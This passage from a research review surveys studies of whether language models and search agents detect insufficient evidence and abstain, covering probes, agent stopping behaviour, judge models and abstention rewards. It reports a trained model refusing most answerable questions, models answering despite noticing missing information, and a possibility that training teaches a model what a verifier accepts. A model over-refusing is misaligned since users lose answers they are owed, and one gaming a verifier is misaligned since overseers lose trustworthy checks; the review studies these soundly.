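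This may explain a result that the paper calls counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions switching from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switching the other way. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, whereas removing random components lowered it by 0.069 and removing the abstention-promoting ones by only 0.03. So the components labelled "commitment-promoting" seem to be the main ones that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

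Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened each kind of component, by up to three times:

| Change | Answers unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger commitment-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The two error rates add up to 61–63% in every row. Strengthening the components made the models more or less willing to answer, but did not help them tell which questions they could answer.

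Reading the components worked better than strengthening them. A small network trained on their contributions to the margin chose correctly between answering and abstaining for 81.4% of questions, while using only the sign of the margin gave 69.2%. A network given randomly chosen components reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components mattered. An existing detector that uses a model's full activations reached 79.2%, so the circuit's advantage over it was fairly small.

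The gains were also uneven. The reported averages imply an accuracy of about 92% on KUQ, 77% on MuSiQue and 75% on SQuAD 2.0. On MuSiQue, the sign of the margin was already right for about 74% of the full sample. KUQ is the dataset where a question's wording reveals the most about whether it can be answered, and the word-count classifier that Kamiński and colleagues used scored 0.94 on the questions they selected from it.

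Without retraining, the network also improved accuracy on two new datasets for all 12 models tested, including two larger ones. Average accuracy rose from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware. Neither dataset is a hard test of transfer. The distractors in the insufficient HotpotQA examples can be easy to recognize as off topic. Kamiński and colleagues found that even a word-count classifier transfers between KUQ and SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.89–0.91.

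### Noticing a missing condition and answering anyway

Reasoning models offer more direct evidence, because their written thinking sometimes mentions the gap. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested two such models. In a typical question, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model must work out how many slices are left without being told how many the pizza had. Other questions came from history, science and medicine.

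Two language-model judges scored each response. One decided whether the response recognised that something was missing, and the other decided whether the model abstained. On samples of 300 responses each, the judges agreed with human labels about 96% of the time. The table shows how often each model detected the problem and how often it abstained.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B: detected | Abstained | Qwen3 30B Thinking: detected | Abstained |
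|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Training that rewards abstention | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The original models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the problem. Detection rates exceeded abstention rates by 27 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32 for Qwen. Even so, most failures to abstain came with no sign that the model had detected the problem. The share was about two-thirds for DeepSeek and 60% for Qwen, assuming that every abstention followed a detection, as it did in a hand-checked sample of 200.

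"Detected" is also a generous term, because the judge was told that each question lacked information, and the human labels used to check it counted implicit mentions. A model could count as having detected the gap if its reasoning questioned the number of slices and then settled on eight. Gu and colleagues scored detection only on questions that lacked information, so the rates don't show how often the same models wrongly doubt that a complete question has enough information.

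A prompt alone narrowed the difference to 4 and 7 points. Judge-Then-Solve, the training method that Gu and colleagues propose, nearly eliminated it. The model must write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before it starts solving. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain, and training rewards it for doing so. It therefore has little opportunity to notice a gap and then keep solving. The method barely improved Qwen's detection over the prompt alone. It also lowered the share of complete questions answered correctly, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

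Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar mismatch in mathematics, although their prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. A small DeepSeek model based on Llama did so for 16.9% of unanswerable problems. It invented an answer for 27.8% and ran out of tokens while still reasoning about the other 55.3%.

When the researchers interrupted unfinished attempts and asked for an answer, the models abstained at some point in more than half of these attempts. The models could often explain the flaw too, but the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable, which was much of what they were supposed to detect themselves.

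Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the activations during reasoning. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. By then, a model may have written that information is missing, and the probe could be detecting that statement. But Kamiński and colleagues later got AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.95 with a related model before it had written anything, so the signal does not come only from written doubts.

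When the probe indicated a gap, Liu and colleagues inserted a warning that the problem might lack information and an instruction not to guess. This raised the small model's abstention rate from 16.9% to 60.9% and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by only one point. Triggering the warning when the model itself answered "I don't know" partway through raised the abstention rate to 53.1% and lowered accuracy by about four points.

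### How far this carries over to retrieval

None of these reasoning studies used retrieved passages. Most of their questions lack a premise, such as a quantity in a maths problem. A missing quantity is hard to overlook because the calculation tends to stop at a definite point without it. Retrieved passages often contain something that could pass for the missing fact, such as another director's birth year, so models may well detect gaps less often in RAG.

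The internal signals may differ too. When Kamiński and colleagues applied probes trained on maths problems to the MuSiQue pairs, and vice versa, AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 depending on the model and layer. A probe that works on incomplete maths problems can therefore do worse than chance on incomplete passages.

It is still plausible that models, including search agents, could sometimes notice a gap in their passages and answer anyway. But the 27- and 32-point differences do not estimate how often this happens with retrieval. In RAG, a model might note that a fact is missing and then correctly supply it from memory. To measure the difference in RAG, researchers would have to score the written reasoning on both sufficient and insufficient passages, and separate out the answers that the model could have given closed-book.

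## Do models that search for themselves stop at the right time?

Unlike a system that searches once, a search agent issues its own searches over several steps and has to judge after each one whether to answer, search again or give up. Each judgment is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent wrongly accepts insufficient evidence 10% of the time and a question needs six searches, it has five chances to stop too early. If the mistakes are independent, it will do so on 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of such questions. Wrongly rejecting sufficient evidence usually does less harm, because the agent can correct the mistake after the next search.

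Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing You Don't Know*, call the two errors over-confidence and over-retrieval. Over-retrieval wastes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one by filling the prompt with distracting text. The number of steps doesn't reliably show which error an agent is making. In an example from *KARL* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped too early, while GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 of its steps without finding the answer. KARL, an agent trained to search, found it at step 155.

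### Searching on after useless results

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on their own judgements of search results. For each HotpotQA question, the agent could search only that question's ten paragraphs. It could take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer.

The researchers made the source fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' collections. In one condition, every result failed. In others, the source recovered after one, two or three failures, started failing at the third result, or worked throughout. An agent that always gave up early or never gave up would therefore do badly in some conditions.

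To get the agent's judgement of a result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy for one word, "useful" or "useless". The agent never saw this exchange, so it could not affect the search. When the source was failing, the agents called 97–100% of its results useless. They weren't simply pessimistic, since most of them called a supporting paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it. (Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.)

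Yet after five "useless" judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. They usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgements in a row on 284 questions and went on to answer one of them. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth, it got 114 right.

Those 114 answers must have come largely from the model's memory, since the source had returned only paragraphs about other questions. They are missed opportunities if the system is meant to answer whenever it can, but not if it is meant to answer only from the passages. Forcing an answer produced no right answer on the other 170 questions. The experiment scored a wrong answer the same as no answer, but many users would prefer no answer.

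The models also had some reason to keep searching, because the basic prompt omitted both the eight-action limit and the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong, and they could stop only by submitting an answer. Zhang and colleagues then added a slower backup search that always worked. On questions where the main source was failing, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by the fourth action 95% of the time, Qwen3-8B 73% and Llama 3.1 8B 17%. So some agents do act on a bad result when they have another source to search, and are mainly reluctant to stop searching altogether.

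### Comparing histories at the same step

Agents can only see a long run of useless results after taking many steps. An agent that has seen five, for example, is on at least its sixth action. If agents answer more often after such runs, they may be responding to the evidence or just to the number of steps they have taken. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

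The score is the rate of answering in the first group minus the rate in the second. An agent that stops after a fixed number of steps would score zero, and one that stops because it has accumulated useless results would score above zero. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02.

An agent with an earlier useful result may have good reason to answer, so a negative score isn't necessarily a fault. A further analysis therefore separated the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current run of useless ones. In the three smaller models, each additional "useless" judgement lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The agents could recognise useless results, but a growing run of them barely affected when they stopped.

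### Stating a rule, a budget or a price

Zhang and colleagues then tried several additions to the prompt. One told the agent it could answer from memory, and the others also gave it more information. The "rule" was to answer after five useless results in a row. The "budget" was the limit of eight actions, with a counter and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong. The "price" was a deduction of 0.05 points per search, against 1 point for a right answer.

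They also had the software running the agent enforce the rule. After five "useless" judgements in a row, the software removed the search actions, so the agent could only answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six conditions. The Haiku figures come from 200 questions and the others from 300. A dash means the researchers did not run that test.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
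|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Permission only | 21.3 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 51.7 | – |
| Rule stated | 20.6 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Budget stated | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 | – |
| Budget and price stated | 32.6 | 31.7 | 45.8 | 57.5 | 66.3 |
| Rule enforced | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Budget stated, rule enforced | 37.5 | 33.7 | 47.8 | 57.8 | – |

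Stating the rule had little effect on the open models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B scored +0.09 and +0.08 on the same-step comparison, against +0.37 and +0.33 when the software enforced the rule. Showing the three smaller models a running count of their "useless" judgements did not make them stop based on that count either.

Enforcing the rule helped every model in the table, but stating the budget worked better for Qwen2.5-7B and about as well for the other open models. Haiku did best when both the budget and the price were stated, scoring 5.2 points higher than with the enforced rule. Part of that lead may come from a fix for formatting errors that its earlier runs lacked.

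The main reason to enforce the rule is that it saves searches. With a stated budget, the three smaller models tended to wait until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer on a failing source moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the number of searches roughly doubled with no gain in accuracy. Under the enforced rule, doubling the budget didn't change when the models stopped.

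A fixed rule can also stop a search just before it would have worked. When the source recovered after five failures, enforcing the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the threshold of five for sources that recover after at most three failures, so developers would have to tune it to their own search system.

Longer reasoning caused the opposite error, stopping too early. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions when the source kept failing, compared with 11% without thinking. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model with thinking on answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result.

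The strongest agent in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, did better than the others without help. It answered 69 of 100 questions with a failing source, and when it stopped depended partly on the evidence. Enforcing the rule still raised its accuracy on that source from 40% to 51%. The problem may therefore be smaller in stronger models, but this one still had it.

### When the useless results are on topic

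A paragraph about an unrelated subject is easy to reject. When the enforced rule used a simple count of the words a result shared with the question, it worked about as well as when it used the agents' own judgements. In RAG, a passage that is on topic but lacks a needed fact is a harder and more common problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the search results with either the question's distractor paragraphs or the question's pages with every supporting fact removed. The table shows how often the agents judged these results useless, and how often they answered after five such judgements in a row.

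| Model | Unrelated paragraphs: answered after five | Distractors: judged useless | Distractors: answered after five | Facts removed: judged useless | Facts removed: answered after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 97.5% | 39 of 200 | 97% | 41 of 202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 282 | 87.9% | 5 of 207 | 81% | 9 of 166 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 86.5% | 26 of 176 | 86% | 26 of 170 |
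| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 84.3% | 40 of 174 | 76% | 26 of 122 |

With the facts removed, the agents answered more often than with unrelated paragraphs, but they still kept searching in at least 77% of cases. Their judgements were also less uniform, which weakens the enforced rule because a single "useful" resets the count. Qwen3-32B made five judgements in a row without a "useful" on 284 questions with unrelated paragraphs, but on only 122 with the facts removed. With the facts removed, enforcing the rule raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 25.3%, which could be chance, while stating the budget raised it to 35.3%.

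Some of the "useful" judgements may have been sensible, because a page without its supporting fact can still suggest what to search for next. The researchers also asked only whether the *latest* result was useful, not whether all the results together were sufficient. An agent that has found the director of *Parasite* but not his year of birth has a useful result but insufficient evidence. The experiment shows that agents are slow to abandon a bad source, but it doesn't show how they behave when they have found only some of the facts they need.

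### Answering too early

By contrast, trained search agents tested on the benchmark SeekBench answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. This figure comes secondhand from *DoGBench* (2026), a later study of agents that write documentation.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* They collected 28,493 agent trajectories on seven question-answering benchmarks. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B, with and without worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the results of each search as sufficient or insufficient, and as clear or unclear. Results that were both sufficient and clear counted as good evidence.

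The 76.5% figure appears in an appendix. The paper's tables give much lower rates:

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| The four trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% |

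The 76.5% and the 35.3% can't both be shares of all trajectories. They would be consistent if 76.5% of the trajectories that never reached good evidence ended in an answer. About 46% of all trajectories would then have never reached it. The 35.3% figure is better documented, and it is well below the untrained model's 63.1%.

Even that rate is uncertain, because GPT-4.1 mini compared each result with the search query that produced it, not with the original question. If an agent searches for the director of *Parasite* and finds the name, its evidence counts as good even though the year of birth is missing. The measure would therefore miss a premature answer at that point. It can also wrongly count an answer as premature when several partial results are sufficient together but none is sufficient alone. The labels are still somewhat informative, since the trained agents were right 31.6% of the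 time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered with none.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies put agents in different situations. The failing source in Zhang and colleagues' study mostly returned paragraphs containing nothing that resembled an answer, so the agents kept looking. An ordinary search often returns something that looks like an answer, such as the wrong director's birth year, and an agent that accepts it stops too early.

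The studies also differ on what counts as an error. In 114 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly from memory after receiving five useless results. Zhang and colleagues counted these answers as successes, but under Shao and colleagues' definition they would all be premature because the agent had never found good evidence.

The agent Search-R1 sometimes stops searching too early and sometimes too late. On a failing source, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. In SeekBench, it answered prematurely least often but most often failed to answer despite good evidence. Both studies suggest that when agents answer depends too little on the evidence. Shao and colleagues found that agents answered at similar times whether or not good evidence had arrived, although the trained agents did slightly better.

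Repetition can also end a search early. *EchoSpec* (2026) varied how many "echoes", passages repeating the same claim, a search could return. Agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of runs with one echo, but in only 20–31% with eight, because the echoes filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. Agents that did reach the primary evidence were no more likely to accept the repeated claim with eight echoes than with one. The main problem was therefore that agents stopped searching too early, not that they misjudged the evidence they found.

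*EchoSpec* found that deleting the primary evidence made every model it tested abstain only 5–10 points more often. Training Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1 cut its abstention rate when the evidence was deleted from 47% to 3–14%. This drop seems to conflict with *SeekBench*, where trained agents gave fewer answers without good evidence. Both results could hold if training makes agents better at finding evidence but less likely to abstain when there is none.

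### Stopping when the evidence is complete

Several systems take the stopping decision away from the agent and give it to a separate model. They differ in what that model reads.

SIM-RAG, built by Yang and colleagues, has the main model write an answer and a rationale after each search. A smaller critic reads the question, the passages, the answer and the rationale, and accepts or rejects the answer. If the critic rejects it, the system searches again. To train the critic, the researchers ran the system on questions with known answers and labelled each attempt "accept" if the answer was right.

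The critic therefore learns to predict whether an answer is correct, although Yang and colleagues describe it as judging whether the information is sufficient. If the model answers correctly from memory, without any passages, the correct label is still "accept". That suits a system that may answer from memory, but not one that must answer from its passages.

With GPT-4 as the main model, SIM-RAG's answers exactly matched the reference on 39.8% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 35.7% for a single search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 46.1% and 28.7%. A trained critic with 783 million parameters worked much better on these multi-hop questions than using GPT-4 as its own critic. SIM-RAG requires training the critic, then generating a full answer and calling the critic in every round.

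Yang and colleagues also tried a perfect critic that had access to the reference answers. On 500 HotpotQA questions, it reached 47.2%, compared with about 30% for the trained critic. This gap overstates what better stopping could achieve, because the perfect critic accepts any right answer the model produces in up to seven attempts, including lucky guesses.

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads only the question and the evidence collected so far. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge identifies what is missing, and the system turns that into its next search. For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", the first search might find that Chris Columbus directed the film. The judge would then report that his country of birth is missing. GPT-4o mini labelled the judge's training data and was instructed to rely only on the text.

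With the same main model and search method, S2G-RAG matched the reference answer on 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, against 32.7% for SIM-RAG. Better stopping explains only part of the gap, because S2G-RAG also selects the most relevant sentences from each document, and its score fell to 39.5% without that step. Removing the judge lowered the score to 27.5%, but this also removed the descriptions of what to search for next.

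The judge is cautious. In 6.44% of the HotpotQA examples, it called the evidence sufficient when the search had not found all the supporting documents. In 31.60%, it called the evidence insufficient when the search had found them all. It therefore matched the label about 62% of the time. Some of its rejections may have been right, because the label depends on which documents the search found, while the judge receives only the sentences the system kept. This caution slows the full system, which took 1.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.38 for a single search. If the judge still calls the evidence insufficient after four searches, the system answers anyway.

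*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks the evidence fact by fact. Before searching, the system lists a claim for each fact needed to answer the question. After every search, a small trained model compares the claims with the newly retrieved sentences, and the agent stops once every claim has a match. The claims come from the benchmark's annotations in one version, while in the other, which a real system could use, a language model writes them from the question alone.

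Two sizes of the same kind of agent made opposite errors in this test. The 3-billion-parameter agent used its full budget of eight searches on 78–88% of questions. The 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped by itself, often before HALT had found every fact. The last two columns of the table use the annotated claims.

| Dataset | 3B agent: searches saved, annotated claims | 3B agent: searches saved, generated claims | 7B agent: stopped before HALT found every fact | 7B agent: accuracy gained by searching on |
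|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | 51% | 8.2 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37% | 17% | 64% | 2.7 points |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | 79% | 4.3 points |

Stopping the smaller agent earlier changed its accuracy by less than two points. The larger agent gained mainly on questions where further searching completed the evidence. On HotpotQA, its accuracy rose by 26.2 points on those questions and by 2.7 points on those where facts were still missing. Generated claims gave the larger agent almost the same gains as annotated ones, but they saved the smaller agent far fewer searches than annotated claims did. A claim written before the search often can't include the bridge fact, which may make the claim harder to match.

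With its checks, HALT processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved, but these tokens are quick to process. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time still fell from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds with generated claims.

The collection in these tests also always contained the missing facts, so further searching could find them. When Roh and Han used all of Wikipedia instead, HALT found every annotated claim for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions and saved 4% of searches. The agent's accuracy was 39.1% on those questions and 10.9% overall. When search is unreliable, the check may therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to trust than when to stop searching.

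## Can training or a separate checker supply the judgement?

If a model answers on insufficient evidence, its developer can either train it to abstain or leave it unchanged and have a separate checker decide when it may answer. Training can easily make a model abstain more often, but making it abstain on the right questions is harder.

### Training on "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues tried the most direct approach, which was to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on examples that included "I don't know" as an answer. They took 2,000 questions with retrieved passages and changed the answers to 400 of them to "I don't know". In one version they chose the 400 at random, and in another they chose questions whose passages their judge had labelled insufficient. The table shows percentages of the test questions.

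| Training | MuSiQue: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Answers only | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| "I don't know" for 400 random questions | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| "I don't know" for 400 with insufficient passages | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

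The last version abstained more and gave fewer right answers than the model trained on answers alone, which is how Joren and colleagues summarise the result. Compared with the untrained model, however, it abstained less on both datasets and also gave fewer right answers.

The training data may explain much of this failure. The judge found sufficient passages for only 44% of the HotpotQA questions that the sample came from, so probably about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples had insufficient passages and about 720 of those still trained the model to answer. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever checkpoint gave the most correct answers, which favours a model that rarely abstains.

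*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, which uses preference training on pairs of responses to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This is meant to teach the model to cite its passages when they support an answer and refuse when they don't.

In a later test, a Trust-Align model refused far too often. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, ran the released 8-billion-parameter version on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. It declined 97.6% of the questions whose supporting passages the search had missed, but correctly answered only 9.7% of those whose passages the search had found. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they added three worked examples to every model's prompt, which may not have suited this model.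 Even so, its low score on answerable questions shows that it had mostly learned to refuse.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If right answers score +1 and everything else scores −1, a guess never scores lower than an abstention, so the model learns to guess.

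Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give abstentions a score of 0 instead. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is above 0 only when *p* is above one half. They trained models on one RAG benchmark and tested them on four. With retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B gave these average results:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
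|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstention scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The score for abstaining, *r*, affects how cautious the model becomes. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2, which is 25% for *r* = −0.5 and 75% for *r* = 0.5. As expected, Llama abstained more often when *r* was higher, on 15.4% of questions in the training benchmark's test set at *r* = −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5.

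Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best because it gives the largest difference between the shares of right and wrong answers. But abstentions also count as 0 in that measure. If they counted as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

Three-way rewards can also make training collapse. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to cross a maze, with the option of retreating to a safe square. When the safe square was worth 0.4 and the goal 1, networks trained with either of two standard methods soon retreated every time. Reducing the safe square's value to 0.1 almost eliminated retreating under one of the methods. Once nearly all attempts end the same way, their scores barely differ,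 so the network has little to learn from.

Arora and colleagues' remedy is to maximise (1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)), where *c* sets how much the model should avoid errors. The first term falls without limit as P(success) approaches zero, so training still pushes the model to try for the goal. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. They did not test the method on retrieved passages.

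### What does a reward for right answers teach?

Chen and colleagues object that such training teaches a model which questions it can answer, not whether its passages support an answer. Suppose the passages name a film's director but omit the year of birth. The model remembers Bong Joon-ho's year of birth, so it can answer the question about *Parasite*. It knows nothing about the director of a second, obscure film. The evidence is equally insufficient for both questions, but TruthRL's rewards differ:

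| Response | *Parasite* | Obscure film |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL: answer | +1 | −1 |
| TruthRL: abstain | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE: treat the passages as sufficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GRACE: declare them insufficient | 1.5 | 1.5 |

TruthRL encourages the model to answer the first question and abstain on the second. Wei and colleagues credit their results to the model better recognizing its "knowledge boundary". The same reward also worked when they supplied no passages, cutting Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%.

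The passages do affect the reward, however, so the objection is only partly right. Adding the obscure director's year of birth to the passages lets the model earn +1 for answering that question. The reward therefore encourages the model to check the passages whenever its memory fails. In effect, TruthRL teaches the policy "answer if you can". The objection matters when the intended policy is "answer only from the passages", or when the model's memory is less reliable in use than it was on the training questions.

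GRACE directly rewards the model for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. The model must either quote its evidence or declare the evidence insufficient, in which case it may still offer an answer from memory. A response in the right format earns 0.5, and a correct judgement earns another 1. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. An answer from memory earns nothing extra. Chen and colleagues include GRACE among the methods they criticise in their main text, but acknowledge in their appendix that it rewards judgements of sufficiency.

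To make the training examples, Zhao and colleagues ran several search methods on each question. They added any missing supporting passages to half of the resulting sets and replaced the supporting passages with distractors in the other half. For testing, they used the top three passages from an ordinary search. The table shows the share of answerable questions each model got right and the share of unanswerable ones it declined to answer. ARENA is another reinforcement learning method, whose reward does not account for missing evidence.

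| Model and training | QASPER: right | QASPER: declined | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on GRACE's data | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
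| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on GRACE's data | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, GRACE made both models decline far more of the unanswerable questions, with little loss on the answerable ones. It helped less on HotpotQA. Qwen declined only 11 more of the 204 unanswerable questions than before training, which could be chance. Llama stopped refusing most answerable questions but also declined half as many unanswerable ones, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave a slightly better balance.

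Zhao and colleagues also tested search agents trained only on whether their final answers were right. They counted a request for another search as a judgement that the evidence was insufficient. On HotpotQA, these agents judged sufficiency correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GRACE. On QASPER, they did about as well as GRACE. The agents had different base models and training data, so the HotpotQA gap cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

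Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *FaithRL* because they trained the same models with different rewards on the full version of MuSiQue. When the passages for a MuSiQue question are insufficient, the only correct response is "I don't know", even if the model remembers the answer. They tested the models on MuSiQue and on versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with one necessary document removed from some examples. Correct refusals count as "right" in these averages.

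| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Right or wrong only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Even the simplest reward produced most of the gain in right responses. On MuSiQue itself, it brought Llama to 79.7%. A model that decided from the question alone would treat both halves of each MuSiQue pair alike, so it could score at most about 50%. A reward based only on outcomes can therefore teach a model to use its passages to decide when to abstain, if the answer key marks remembered answers wrong.

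The models may have partly learned to detect the leftover cue that the shortcut audit found in MuSiQue's passages. But they also improved on the other two datasets, where Gui and colleagues made the insufficient examples differently, so the cue probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

FaithRL sets the reward for a right response to the model's initial error rate, and the penalty for a wrong one to its initial rate of right responses. A model that starts with 54% right and 33% wrong gets +0.33 for a right response and −0.54 for a wrong one, so the penalty is relatively larger for a more accurate model. FaithRL also uses a verifier to check whether each reasoning step uses the required evidence. Training then rewards only the steps that pass if the response scores above average, and penalizes only the steps that fail if it doesn't.

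During FaithRL training, the share of Qwen's steps that passed this check rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Under the other two rewards, answers improved but the share of supported steps did not rise meaningfully. Some of FaithRL's rise may come from the model learning what the verifier accepts, since the verifier's verdicts are part of the training. Compared with TruthRL's reward, FaithRL cut the rate of wrong answers by 3.3 percentage points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. It also took 13.7% more computing time than the simplest reward and requires a dataset that marks the necessary evidence.

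### Training at the point where evidence becomes sufficient

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, train a model on the same question with increasing amounts of evidence. Each question has four contexts, which for the *Parasite* question might be:

| Context | Evidence | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | A passage about another film | Abstain |
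| C1 | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* | Abstain |
| C2 | The same, plus Bong's year of birth | 1969 |
| C3 | The same, plus the film's award | 1969 |

They built 2,400 of these chains, 800 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Automatic checks rejected a chain if C0 or C1 leaked the answer, if C2 did not support it, or if the added text in C3 changed it.

For each context, the training computes a score *s* = log P(answer) − log P(abstain), usually from the first token of each response. A positive score means that the model favours answering. The model learns the correct response to every context in the ordinary way, and four further penalties act on the scores:

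- **Before the boundary:** max(0, *s*₀ + *m*) + max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) pushes the scores for C0 and C1 below −*m*, where *m* is a chosen margin.
- **At the boundary:** max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂) pushes the score for C1 below −*m* and the score for C2 above *m*.
- **After the boundary:** max(0, *s*₂ − *s*₃ − *δ*) penalises a drop of more than *δ* when the redundant text arrives.
- **Ordinary questions:** max(0, *m* − *s*) keeps the model willing to answer other questions with sufficient evidence.

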